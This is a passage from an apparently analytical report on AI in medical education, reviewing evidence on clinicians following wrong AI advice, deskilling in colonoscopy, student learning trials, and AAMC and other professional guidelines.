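When errors are rare, clinicians also get little practice at spotting them. A resident who consulted the stronger model five times a week for 50 weeks would receive about five wrong answers, and might never learn that some of them were wrong. A long run of good advice builds trust, so the mammogram experiment began with one.

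Real model errors are also not independent of human errors, because cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) analysed 5,264 readings that pathologists made with a model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of them (2.3 percent), and in 93 of those the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the model's error.

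In 81 of the 93 readings, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so the errors are weaker evidence of automation bias than they appear. In the other 12, the pathologist went from right to wrong with AI. Over the whole trial, pathologists went from wrong to right with AI 477 times. The model did far more good than harm, but the pathologists were a poor safeguard against its errors, mainly because they could not diagnose those cases correctly on their own.

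### Responsibility for the decision

The usual rule is that a clinician who uses AI remains responsible for the decision. This is reasonable because the clinician can examine the patient and may have information the model lacks, such as that one blood pressure reading was taken twice. Patients also need someone who can explain the decision and answer for it. A clinician who could blame the software would also have less reason to check its advice.

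But responsibility does not enable anyone to recognise an error. Some physicians still followed wrong advice after they had been trained, had written their own answer first or had been given access to sources. Judging them only by the outcome would be unfair, especially if following the model was sensible on the evidence they had. It could also be dangerous, because clinicians who feared blame for trusting AI might reject good advice to protect themselves. *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence (2026)* is the registration of a completed trial that tests how such rules change doctors' behaviour, but it has no posted results.

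It would be fairer to judge clinicians by whether they formed an independent view and followed up findings that did not fit. The physician in the invented vignette would fail this standard for not repeating the blood pressure measurement, which would have taken a minute. A pathologist who examined a slide carefully and made the same mistake as the model would pass.

The hospital should be responsible for AI errors that a careful clinician could not have caught. It chose the tool, and it can compare thousands of the tool's recommendations with diagnoses that later tests confirmed, whereas a single doctor sees too few errors to find a pattern. It can also set up the software so that users enter their own diagnosis before they see the AI's.

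Students cannot carry the final responsibility, so their supervisors need to know where a diagnosis came from. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, suggest that a lack of supervision may partly explain why AI misled the students tested by Teng and colleagues. Supervision works less well if the student presents a chatbot's diagnosis as their own. A supervisor who has consulted the same chatbot may then mistake the student's agreement for an independent second opinion. The student should therefore report their own first diagnosis, what the AI suggested and why they changed their mind.

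## Whether reliance on AI weakens clinical skill

Following wrong AI advice leads to a mistake with one patient, but a doctor who loses the ability to work without AI may do worse with every patient they see when the tool is off, even if its advice was always right. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

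### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these unaided colonoscopies with those from the three months before the AI was introduced. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after its introduction because doctors were still getting used to it.

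The 19 doctors were experts who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

| | Before AI | After AI, switched off | After AI, switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
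| Colonoscopies with an adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Detection rate | 28.4 percent | 22.4 percent | 25.3 percent |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centres. Rogelberg (2025) reports that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, who suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may search less carefully without one.

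### Other explanations for the fall

The doctors did 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. They may have rushed in the second period, or the extra procedures may only have replaced screening work. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. The study has no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would show whether they hurried.

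The suspension may also have changed which patients the centres saw. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The adjusted analysis accounts for both differences, but it uses only two age groups, divided at 60. It also can't fully correct for the reason for referral, which was unknown in 37 percent of cases.

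The results with AI switched on are a good reason to take these explanations seriously. If doctors had only become careless when the AI was off, the AI should have made up for this when it was on. Yet the rate with AI was also below the original 28.4 percent, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A change in patients or working conditions would lower both rates, but so would a loss of skill that the AI only partly offset. The comparison therefore cannot show which caused the decline.

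The fall was also uneven, with the detection rate dropping from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 male doctors, which was not a significant change for the men. If all the doctors had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the five women would have found about 26 of these. Some of the early rates may have been unusually high by chance, and those would probably have fallen anyway. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the two centres that started highest and fell furthest.

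*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises critics' other objections. One is that the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the number of advanced adenomas would both have fallen significantly if doctors had lost skill, but neither did. This objection is weaker than it sounds. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or 20 percent, about the same proportion as the detection rate. Advanced adenomas did not fall at all, but they were so rare that the data are compatible with a drop of almost half.

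### Later studies in Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

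| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |

The experienced doctors' odds of finding such a polyp after AI were 0.93 times their odds before it (95 percent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), without adjustment for differences between the patients. The interval excludes the unadjusted Polish estimate of 0.70, so a lasting loss that large is unlikely in this group.

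Both results may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they probably never depended on it much. A doctor who had become worse only at spotting the smallest growths would not have scored lower in the Norwegian study.

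The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker. On average, they reached the final phase almost two years into the study, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their ability to detect polyps without AI did not decline. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, accepts this as a sign that deskilling may be less of a problem there, but notes that doctors found large adenomas and cancers more often without AI than with it. The letter suggests that the AI draws attention to trivial growths, which would distract doctors while it is on rather than weaken their skill.

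*Augmentation or erosion?* classes the Polish finding as a "signal", its term for evidence from a single study or a design open to other explanations. That seems right. Budzyń and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns doctors to periods with and without AI, which would be much more informative.

### What experts cannot show about trainees

All 19 Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas years before the AI arrived, so their results could show deskilling but not never-skilling. To detect never-skilling, researchers have to compare people who trained with AI to people who trained without it, and test both groups without AI. They cannot look for a drop in scores, because someone who never learned a skill has no earlier score to drop from. *AI as Teammate* (2026) suggests that never-skilling is harder to notice for this reason, and reports that there is still no direct evidence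 of it in clinical trainees.

The closest study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI had a higher detection rate when working without it than doctors who had learned without AI. It compared three doctors from each group, all of whom had completed at least 500 supervised procedures. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training, the AI-trained doctors had a detection rate of 35.5 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. They also seem to have spent longer inspecting the bowel, perhaps because frequent alerts had taught them to look carefully.

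The study covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who had not been randomly assigned to their training. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six are AI-trained, so even if all three had outperformed every other doctor, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

Colonoscopy is also well suited to training with AI. A box on the screen marks a growth the trainee overlooked, so the trainee can look again and learn to recognise similar ones. A chatbot that lists diagnoses may instead do the reasoning the trainee was supposed to practise.

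### AI as a practice patient

AI can also give students more practice. *AI-Standardized Clinical Examination Training on OSCE Performance* (Lavigne, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports a French trial of 247 students near the start of their clerkships. All received standard training, and half also had access to an AI platform for 2.5 months. According to Xi, the platform offered 16 written cases in which GPT-4 played the patient, then scored the student and gave feedback.

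Students with access to the platform had a median OSCE score of 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.7 for those without it (95 percent confidence interval for the difference, 0 to 1.2). The examiners did not know who had used it. The groups did not differ at a station on examining the ear, a physical skill that typed conversations could hardly teach. This suggests that the gain came from the practice and not from greater motivation in the AI group.

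The gain was small, and each student completed only two clinical stations besides the ear examination. The trial did not give the other students as much extra practice, so it cannot show whether AI works better than rehearsing with a classmate. But some of those students may have practised with AI on their own, which would have made the platform look less useful than it was.

Borg et al. (2026) also found a benefit from AI feedback. In an eight-minute OSCE with an actor, students who received it averaged 7.39 out of 10, compared with 6.68 in the comparison group. The marker again did not know which group each student was in.

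In Lavigne's trial, the AI supplied the patient's answers and the student had to decide what to ask. The result is good evidence for using AI as a practice patient, but it does not show that students learn well when AI supplies the diagnosis.

### Testing students after the tool is gone

Few trials have let medical students use AI and then tested them later without it, and most of those measured memory. Kalam, Masoud and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Learning Tool for Medical Students*, gave 33 first-year students a ten-question quiz. Depending on their group, the students could consult ChatGPT, other websites or course materials. A week later they took the same quiz without help.

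| Resource for the first quiz | Score with the resource | Score a week later without it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.6 | 6.2 |
| Other websites | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| Course materials | 6.6 | 4.4 |

The later differences were not statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The trial found no sign that ChatGPT harmed memory. The high first score mainly shows that students can look things up.

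*Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students* tested a chatbot built around the course in a randomised trial of 44 students. Students prepared better and did better in group discussions when they had access to the chatbot, but their later knowledge did not improve significantly.

In a larger study, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention*, Padmavathi, Murugan and colleagues (2026) had Indian medical students study one family of antibiotics from textbooks and later another with AI. A month after each session, the students averaged 7.8 out of 30 on the textbook topic and 15.5 on the AI topic. However, everyone studied in the same order, and one topic may have been easier to remember. Before the AI session, the students had also taken a full round of follow-up tests, so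 they probably expected another and may have studied for it.

None of these studies followed students who had relied on AI for months and then had to diagnose patients without it. The clearest evidence of the danger comes from school mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues let some of about 1,000 high-school students use GPT-4 freely during practice. These students scored 48 percent higher in practice than students without it but 17 percent lower on a later exam without AI, so a teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought they were ahead.

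Bastani and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions. This version largely prevented the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

Unrestricted AI does not always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. On an unaided test a week later, the students who had been allowed AI scored 3.9 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 50 percent. Most students who used AI asked it for explanations.

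The benefit faded for students who had AI do the writing, but the evidence for this is thin. About 70 percent of the students allowed to use AI did so, and only 9 percent of those users, about seven people, mainly had it do the work. They chose to use it that way, so they may also have been less interested in the topic.

### How effort may build skill

The usual explanation for these results is that people learn by trying to produce an answer themselves. Experienced clinicians have many illness scripts, which are mental summaries that link a disease to the people who tend to get it, what it does in the body and the signs it causes. Students build these scripts by forming hypotheses and finding out where they went wrong.

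The student who suspected pneumonia in a breathless woman, for example, had to predict what else pneumonia would cause. The patient had no fever, and pneumonia did not explain her swollen calf. When a scan showed a clot in her lung, the student learned that breathlessness with a swollen leg should suggest one and that a recent cough can mislead. A student who gets the same diagnosis from an AI tool has made no prediction to correct.

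This account fits the mathematics experiment well, since hints, unlike solutions, leave the student something to work out. But it does not imply that beginners should work without help. Greengrass describes the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps a beginner becomes redundant or even disruptive once the learner has a good mental model. Beginners may therefore gain the most from explanations, as long as they still do some of the reasoning.

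### Commit to a diagnosis first

In many proposals for teaching with AI, students first reason on their own. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* describes an exercise in which students pick out the important findings, list possible diagnoses and defend their choice. They then consult AI and may revise their answer, and a teacher marks both versions against a rubric. Marking the first version gives students more reason to think hard about it.

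There is some evidence, including the experiment by Xu and colleagues, that this order protects against wrong advice, but none that it builds skill. In a trial listed on Veeva, 70 physicians either used a customised GPT-4 immediately or worked with conventional resources first. This appears to be the trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis in both orders. It measured how well physicians did with AI, but testing whether they had learned would require assessing them later without it.

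### Justify agreement as well as disagreement

Students can then explain why they accept or reject the AI's suggestion. If the chatbot proposes pneumonia for the breathless woman, a student who agrees should have to account for the swollen calf, and one who disagrees should name a test that would show whether the diagnosis is right. If only students who disagreed had to give reasons, agreeing would be easier.

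This works best aloud, because a student can ask a chatbot to write a justification. It also suits teachers who know less about AI than their students do, a problem that *Deskilling dilemma* describes. A supervisor can ask which finding rules out a clot without understanding how a model works.

The evidence for this step is mostly indirect. Physicians in the CORA study checked the AI's citations and still gave up some correct diagnoses, so checking the AI's reasons does not reliably catch its errors. No trial seems to have tested whether regular justification makes students better at diagnosis when they work alone.

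### Keep some assessment free of AI

Schools can also test students without AI, for instance in oral examinations or OSCEs. The argument for this is stronger than for the other two steps because it does not depend on a theory of learning. In the mathematics experiment, only the exam without AI revealed the problem. Schools can use unaided tests to identify students who need more practice, and students who expect such a test have a reason to learn, though testing alone does not prevent never-skilling.

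*AI as Teammate* proposes deciding task by task how long students should practice without AI, since a student may be ready to use it for reading heart tracings and still need to take patient histories without it. This is sensible but demanding, because teachers would have to test each skill separately.

Checking practising doctors is harder. A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies by a single doctor before AI was introduced, and another 820 after, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall like the one in the Polish study. The doctors in that study averaged about 42 before and 34 after. Hospitals would have to pool results from many doctors, or test individuals on recorded cases where the right answer is known.

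### Whether some skills can lapse

Losing a skill is not always bad. Few doctors now count blood cells under a microscope, because machines do it faster and more accurately. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* argues that AI will augment physicians and can take over repetitive work such as documentation. Students have limited time, and practising something a machine does reliably leaves less of it for other things.

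Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often doctors use AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If this is correct and reliance on AI lowers unaided detection by 6.0 points, the average change in the detection rate is 8.1*a* − 6.0(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of colonoscopies in which doctors use AI. This is positive when *a* is above about 43 percent, so patients would gain on average if doctors used AI in most procedures.

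The Polish centres used AI in 53 percent of colonoscopies in the second period, yet overall detection fell from 28.4 to 24.0 percent. Either something other than reliance lowered detection, or AI helped less than the trials suggest. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the trials may have overestimated the benefit if their doctors had already become worse at working without AI. A hospital should therefore measure the benefit in its own practice before it accepts the loss of a skill.

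Rare outages are a fairly weak objection to relying on AI for colonoscopy. If AI were unavailable for 1 percent of procedures, the average gain would still be almost 8 points, and the hospital could postpone most of the affected examinations. But a patient who may have a clot in the lung can't wait for the software to come back. An outage can also affect every doctor in a hospital at once, so there may be no unaffected colleague to ask. Doctors should therefore be able to recognise and begin treating emergencies without AI, however rarely it fails.

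Constant access to AI is also less certain in some places. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* points out that rural areas and poorer countries often lack reliable internet or electricity. A doctor who trained with AI at a well-equipped hospital may later work somewhere without it.

Supervising AI also requires skill, perhaps the kind that fades first. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research finding that automation left manual flying skills largely intact but weakened pilots' ability to keep track of a situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. In the lung pathology study, the pathologists missed most of the model's errors because they could not diagnose those cases correctly on their own.

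Not every doctor has to be able to catch every error, because a small group of specialists can keep up the unaided skill needed to investigate problems and evaluate new systems. Some trainees must still learn the task without AI to become these specialists, even if most do not.

Questioning and examining patients is different, because a diagnostic model depends on what the clinician reports. If the student never looks at the woman's legs, her swollen calf will be missing from the model's input, and a more accurate model would not solve the problem. Every student who will see patients needs this skill, and enough clinical reasoning to know which findings to look for.

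## Professional guidelines and what reviews say about them

Professional bodies have published guidelines on many of the problems in these cases, from biased screening to students who use a chatbot in place of their own reasoning. In the United States, the AAMC issued one set of principles in July 2024 for choosing students and residents, and another in January 2025 for medical education in general. Both sets are advisory, and neither describes any inspection or penalty.

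### Six principles for selection

The AAMC's *Principles for Responsible AI in Medical School and Residency Selection* (2025) explains how schools and residency programs can put each of the 2024 principles into practice.

| Principle | What a school would have to do |
|---|---|
| Balance prediction and understanding | Define the qualities it wants in a student, choose a tool no more complex than necessary, and be able to explain the results |
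| Protect against algorithmic bias | Appoint an oversight committee, check the data, run a pilot and audit the tool every year |
| Provide notice and explanation | Tell applicants how it may share their data, and consider stating on its website where it uses AI |
| Protect data privacy | Publish an AI privacy policy, collect only the data it needs, and let applicants ask for their data to be removed |
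| Incorporate human judgment | Involve nontechnical experts from design to error analysis, train administrators, and use AI only to support decisions |
| Monitor and evaluate | Review the tool after each application cycle and keep a technical report on its development and use |

Some of these steps are demanding. For example, applicants should be able to have their data removed from a school's models as well as its files, but removing one person's influence from a trained model usually means retraining it without their data. A school that bought its model could not do this itself, so it would need the vendor's agreement before signing the contract.

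Other steps are weaker than the principle suggests. The AAMC writes that applicants have a right to know about automated systems, but only advises schools to "consider indicating on the website" that they use AI. A school could follow this advice and still decide not to disclose its use of AI.

The AAMC also tells schools to use AI as decision support, but does not require a person to read an application before the school rejects it. Zucker could therefore claim to meet this principle even though its model seems to determine most rejections, but an applicant whose file nobody opened could reasonably dispute that.

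The AAMC's seven advisers included Graham Keir, the first author of the Zucker study, and deans from George Washington University and the University of Cincinnati, both of which plan to use AI screening. People who build these systems know where the systems fail, but they also have an interest in rules their own schools can meet. The panel included two doctors in advanced specialist training but no medical students.

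### The bias principle in practice

The AAMC's *Protect Against Algorithmic Bias* describes five steps. Suppose a school with 5,000 applicants a year wants to use a screening model like Zucker's.

A school following the AAMC's guidance first forms an oversight committee that includes AI experts and community members. The AAMC does not require the committee to be independent of the people who built the model. A school would be wise to insist on independence, since Geoffrey Franglen's colleagues at St George's relied on him to vouch for the program he had written.

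The committee then checks the training data for groups with few applicants and for outcomes with known biases. Checking for bias is harder because records of past invitations do not show whether the decisions were fair. The school could ask new readers to judge a sample of old files with details such as names and family background hidden. If their choices differ sharply from the original decisions for some groups, those decisions are a poor basis for training.

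The next step is a pilot with little or nothing at stake. The school might run the model in the background while people read every file, as NYU did. In a hypothetical pilot of 1,000 applicants, a fifth are the first generation of their family to attend college.

| | First-generation applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 800 |
| Committee would invite | 40 | 160 |
| Model also recommends | 28 | 136 |
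| Recall | 70 percent | 85 percent |

The model misses 30 percent of the first-generation applicants the committee wants, compared with 15 percent of the other applicants it wants. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the 15-point gap runs from about 0 to 30 points, so the school could accurately report that it found no statistically significant difference. If the same rates held for all 5,000 applicants, the interval would be about 8 to 22 points. The model would then miss 60 first-generation applicants the committee wanted, 30 more than if it missed them at the same rate as the others.

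The AAMC does not say how many applicants a pilot needs, which rates to compare or how large a gap is acceptable. Two schools could therefore both comply with its guidance while applying different fairness tests to the same model and reaching opposite conclusions.

Once the model is in use, the school should not change the process during an application cycle, so that early and late applicants face the same rules. This is sensible unless someone finds a serious fault. Thalamus corrected the grades in Cortex in the middle of a season, which was better than leaving them wrong until the next one. A school that finds a serious fault could switch the model off, have people read the remaining files and review the applications already rejected.

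The last step is a yearly audit with a team of experts, who may use software such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 to look for bias. By then, nobody is reading most of the rejected files, so the school no longer knows whom the committee would have invited and cannot calculate recall. It can still compare interview rates, but to repeat the pilot's comparison it would need to review a random sample of rejected files, like the one suggested for Zucker. The AAMC does not mention such a sample, and an audit without one can easily miss the error that harms applicants most, which is rejecting people the committee would have invited.

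This principle also conflicts somewhat with the one on privacy. A school that collects as little personal data as possible may not know which applicants belong to the groups it needs to compare. The solution, as with ethnicity on the UCCA form, is to collect the information but show it only to the auditors.

### Seven principles for medical education

The AAMC's *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* addresses educators, staff and learners, and covers teaching and assessment as well as admissions. In plain words, the seven principles are:

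- People should use their own judgement to decide when and how to use AI.
- Schools should disclose their use of AI and teach students to explain the technology to patients.
- All students should have access to AI tools, so schools need to invest in infrastructure and work with one another.
- Teachers need training and a safe setting in which to try AI.
- Medical educators should develop AI courses with experts in fields such as computer science and ethics.
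- Schools should protect personal data wherever they use AI, including in admissions, advising and assessment.
- Schools should evaluate AI tools often, in the setting where people use them.

For transparency, the AAMC's accompanying advice recommends a record of each tool, its purpose, the data it handles and how its algorithm works. Students and staff should be able to read this record and report concerns. At St George's, this might have allowed William Evans to raise concerns with someone other than his manager.

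None of the seven principles specifically covers who is responsible for an error or how a student can appeal against an AI-assisted grade, which is a notable gap in a document about medical education.

According to a published note, ChatGPT 4.0 generated the initial draft of the principles on September 19, 2024. The AAMC, working with an expert review committee, completed version 1.0 on January 3, 2025, and version 2.0 on July 31.

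The disclosure follows the AAMC's own advice on transparency, and it is not improper for experts to rework a chatbot's draft. But a draft can shape what reviewers think about, as early AI advice did in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Reviewers may correct a poor sentence without noticing that a subject is missing. The note omits the prompt and the draft, so outsiders cannot tell how much of ChatGPT's text survived.

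*AI Governance*, from the American Association of Colleges of Osteopathic Medicine (AACOM), explains that AACOM similarly used Google's NotebookLM to turn more than 50 sources, including other institutions' guidelines, into policy templates and audit tools, which people then edited. If AI keeps producing new guidelines from old ones, guidelines may become more alike without anyone having tested their advice.

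### Frameworks from other bodies

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, assigns duties more clearly than the AAMC does. *Advancing AI in medical education through ethics, evidence and equity* sets separate duties for the people who develop AI tools, the administrators who introduce them and the educators who use them. Administrators "must retain authority over high stakes decisions" such as whether a student advances. Educators must have a way to raise concerns about AI results and potentially override them. The AMA also wants each use of AI to contribute to research on whether it works.

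These duties give a student someone to hold responsible. But the AMA does not say what an administrator has to do to exercise this authority, and the authority means little if a dean approves AI marks in bulk.

The International Advisory Committee for Artificial Intelligence (IACAI), which the AAMC convened with four international organisations, has a wider membership. The AAMC's *International Advisory Council for AI* lists 18 members in 12 countries, none in Africa. IACAI's *Educator Matrix* (2026) covers 12 areas and makes recommendations at five levels, from the individual teacher to an international consortium.

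IACAI addresses several problems in the earlier cases more directly than the AAMC's seven principles do. It recommends that teachers distinguish what students can do with AI from what they can do alone, and that schools monitor clinical skills for decay. It also advises schools to put more effort into designing good assessments than into detecting AI. In a companion *Learner Matrix*, IACAI favours education over punishment and calls for due process when a school enforces its AI rules, which would have helped the Dartmouth students.

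The level of detail is also a weakness. The area that includes admissions has 28 recommendations, with no indication of which matter most. A school could adopt the easy ones, such as offering staff training, and leave out monitoring for bias.

The AAMC's 2026 framework, *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, concerns the skills that learners need to use AI safely and responsibly, and a school could teach those skills well and still use a biased screening model.

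A mostly Canadian and American project called Health CARE-AI tried to base its guidance on broader agreement. *Principles for Responsible AI in Health Professions Education, Research, and Care* (Sonnenberg, Wiljer and colleagues, 2026) reports the project's Delphi study, in which participants rate statements over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. The 303 participants included patients and caregivers. An early draft described responsible use as a personal responsibility, but the final ten principles describe it as a duty of institutions and teams as well as individuals.

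Of the 75 people who completed the last round, 72 agreed that the framework clearly defined what professionalism requires. This support is weaker than it sounds because only about half of those who started the first survey finished it, and the researchers invited people to the second survey based on their interest. Participants also rejected none of the 61 statements in the first round, which suggests that the statements were hard to disagree with. Sonnenberg and colleagues point out that nobody has systematically validated the AAMC's principles in practice. Their own principles have not been validated this way either, because agreement that a principle is good does not show that it works.

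### Guidance outside the United States

*Regulation and Ethical Frameworks for AI in Health Professions Education* (Ahmed and Khayal, 2026) describes several countries as more proactive than the United States. In Britain, the General Medical Council and the Medical Schools Council emphasise professional judgement over bans, in line with principles from the Russell Group of research universities. The European Network for Academic Integrity wants students to be open about using AI and treats only unauthorised use as misconduct. Australia's higher education regulator advises universities to assess how students work, because AI can easily imitate a written product. In Canada, the body that oversees specialist training favours adding digital skills to existing residency requirements.

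The evidence for this contrast is weak. Ahmed and Khayal gave the Russell Group, European and Australian documents their lowest quality rating, and said that policy documents are not evidence of what institutions do. They also excluded publications not in English, which may explain why they describe no national guidance from Asia.

Reviews found that rules in low- and middle-income countries were often absent, new or copied from richer countries. Copied policies can be impossible to follow. For example, a large American school may be able to afford a yearly audit by a team of experts, but a school without reliable internet access may not.

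### Rules with consequences

Guidance becomes binding only when a body with power over a school, student or doctor adopts it.

| Type of rule | Who must follow it | Who checks | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAMC, AMA, IACAI and Health CARE-AI frameworks | Nobody | The school, if it chooses | None |
| A school's own AI policy | Its students and staff | The school | Disciplinary action |
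| General Medical Council's professional standards | Doctors in Britain | The council | Restrictions on practice or loss of registration |
| US accreditation standards | Schools that award the MD degree | The accrediting body | Loss of accreditation |

Medical schools' AI policies tend to restrict students more than the schools themselves. AACOM's *School of Medicine Policy on Student Use of Generative AI in UME*, a template for schools, classes using AI to write an assignment without permission as plagiarism. *An audit of AI-related documents across U.S. Medical schools* (Rush, Byram and colleagues, 2025) found that schools' documents emphasised academic integrity over strategic planning and had substantial gaps in how schools review their use of AI. A school that never audits its marking software therefore faces nothing comparable to the hearing a student may face for misusing a chatbot.

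Accreditation could change this. The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME), which the AAMC and AMA sponsor, accredits US MD programs. Its *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2026) contains the 12 standards that take effect in July 2027. The first six, which range from leadership to curriculum design, do not mention AI. The other six cover areas such as assessment and student selection.

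Some general requirements could apply to AI. Schools must follow fair and impartial processes, document that they do so, and have a policy against discrimination. The AAMC also advises schools to document their selection tools in line with LCME requirements. An accreditation team could ask how a school knows that its screening model is fair, but because the duty is general, the team decides whether to ask and what counts as a good answer.

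In June 2024 the LCME identified ten challenges for medical education. The second on its list is the effect of technology, including AI, on teaching, assessment and health care. The LCME says its early work concentrated on other challenges, such as finance and competition for clerkship places. It opened draft standards for 2028–29 to public comment from July to September 2026. Any new AI requirement in those standards would take effect about four years after the LCME listed the challenge.

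In *Preparing for the future of medical education over the next five years*, an expert panel describes an urgent need to update accreditation standards for AI and other new competencies. Like the AAMC's competencies, this recommendation is about what students should learn. Requiring tests of the software that selects and marks students would be a separate reform.

### What the scoping reviews found

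*Ethical considerations for teaching with artificial intelligence* (Itani, Gronseth and colleagues) and *The ethical challenges in the integration of artificial intelligence* (Li, Yan and Lai) are scoping reviews of the research on ethics in this field, both published in autumn 2025. A scoping review maps what people have written on a subject and usually doesn't judge the quality of each study.

| | Itani and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
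|---|---|---|
| Publication dates covered | January 2018 to October 2023 | January 2010 to August 2024 |
| Records found | 193 | 1,192 |
| Papers included | 82 | 50 |
| Most common country | United States (27 papers) | China (10 papers) |
| Most prominent concern | Bias | Privacy and data security |

In the review by Itani and colleagues, 74 percent of papers discussed bias, 65 percent privacy, 44 percent transparency, 40 percent responsibility, 37 percent informed consent and 30 percent accountability. Li and colleagues found similar concerns and also discussed excessive dependence on AI and patients' control over their data.

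Both reviews recommend representative training data, regular audits for bias, stronger data protection, more transparent AI and training in AI ethics. Li and colleagues also call for laws that establish who is liable for AI errors, and for teaching that combines AI with traditional methods.

Some of these remedies are less reliable than the reviews suggest. Representative data would not have helped at St George's, because the past decisions were biased. More transparent AI can do harm, as misleading explanations and convincing citations did in the trials where the advice was wrong.

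Li and colleagues point out that the remedies can conflict. Strict privacy protection can stop outsiders from examining a model's training data, which makes bias harder to find. They suggest asking students, patients and others how much privacy they would give up for better education.

Their review has some minor flaws that don't affect its main findings. The published exclusions leave 51 papers instead of 50, and the text and table give different counts of how many of the papers were themselves reviews. An AI tool, Kimi, helped screen papers and extract information, although two researchers checked its output against the originals.

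### How little of the research is empirical

Itani and colleagues classified only 24 of the 82 papers they reviewed, or 29 percent, as empirical. The rest were 30 reviews, 23 editorials or other opinion pieces, and five theoretical papers. They concluded that the field was still largely exploratory.

The shortage looks worse in the detailed counts, where only four of the 21 papers that focused on ethical principles were empirical. Ten of the 24 empirical papers concerned readiness for AI, AI competencies, or what students and teachers knew or thought about AI. Such studies can show that students worry about unfair marking, but they can't show whether the marking is unfair.

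Li and colleagues do not give a comparable figure. They sorted papers by labels such as "article" and "viewpoint", and the label "article" does not show whether a paper involved data collection. Ahmed and Khayal searched up to January 2025 for their more recent review and later added two papers. Of their 34 sources, seven were empirical and 17 were conceptual.

However, this result is partly due to how Itani and colleagues searched. They looked for papers that used the words "ethics" or "ethical", which favours papers that discuss ethics over papers that measure outcomes. The search would have missed a study that counted a screening model's errors without using either word. It also ended in October 2023, two years before the review appeared. Since then, researchers have run randomised trials of wrong AI advice and of AI practice patients, and have measured how well LLMs mark examinations.

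The claim that there is little empirical work is therefore out of date for some of the most important questions here, such as whether doctors notice errors. There still seems to be little empirical work on the guidelines themselves.

### Whether guidelines change practice

None of these reviews reports a study that compared a school's behaviour before and after it adopted a guideline. Ahmed and Khayal come closest, writing that AI literacy programs made learners less likely to depend on AI uncritically. But they support this claim with guides from an international educators' association, and they class all the guides from that association in their review as conceptual papers.

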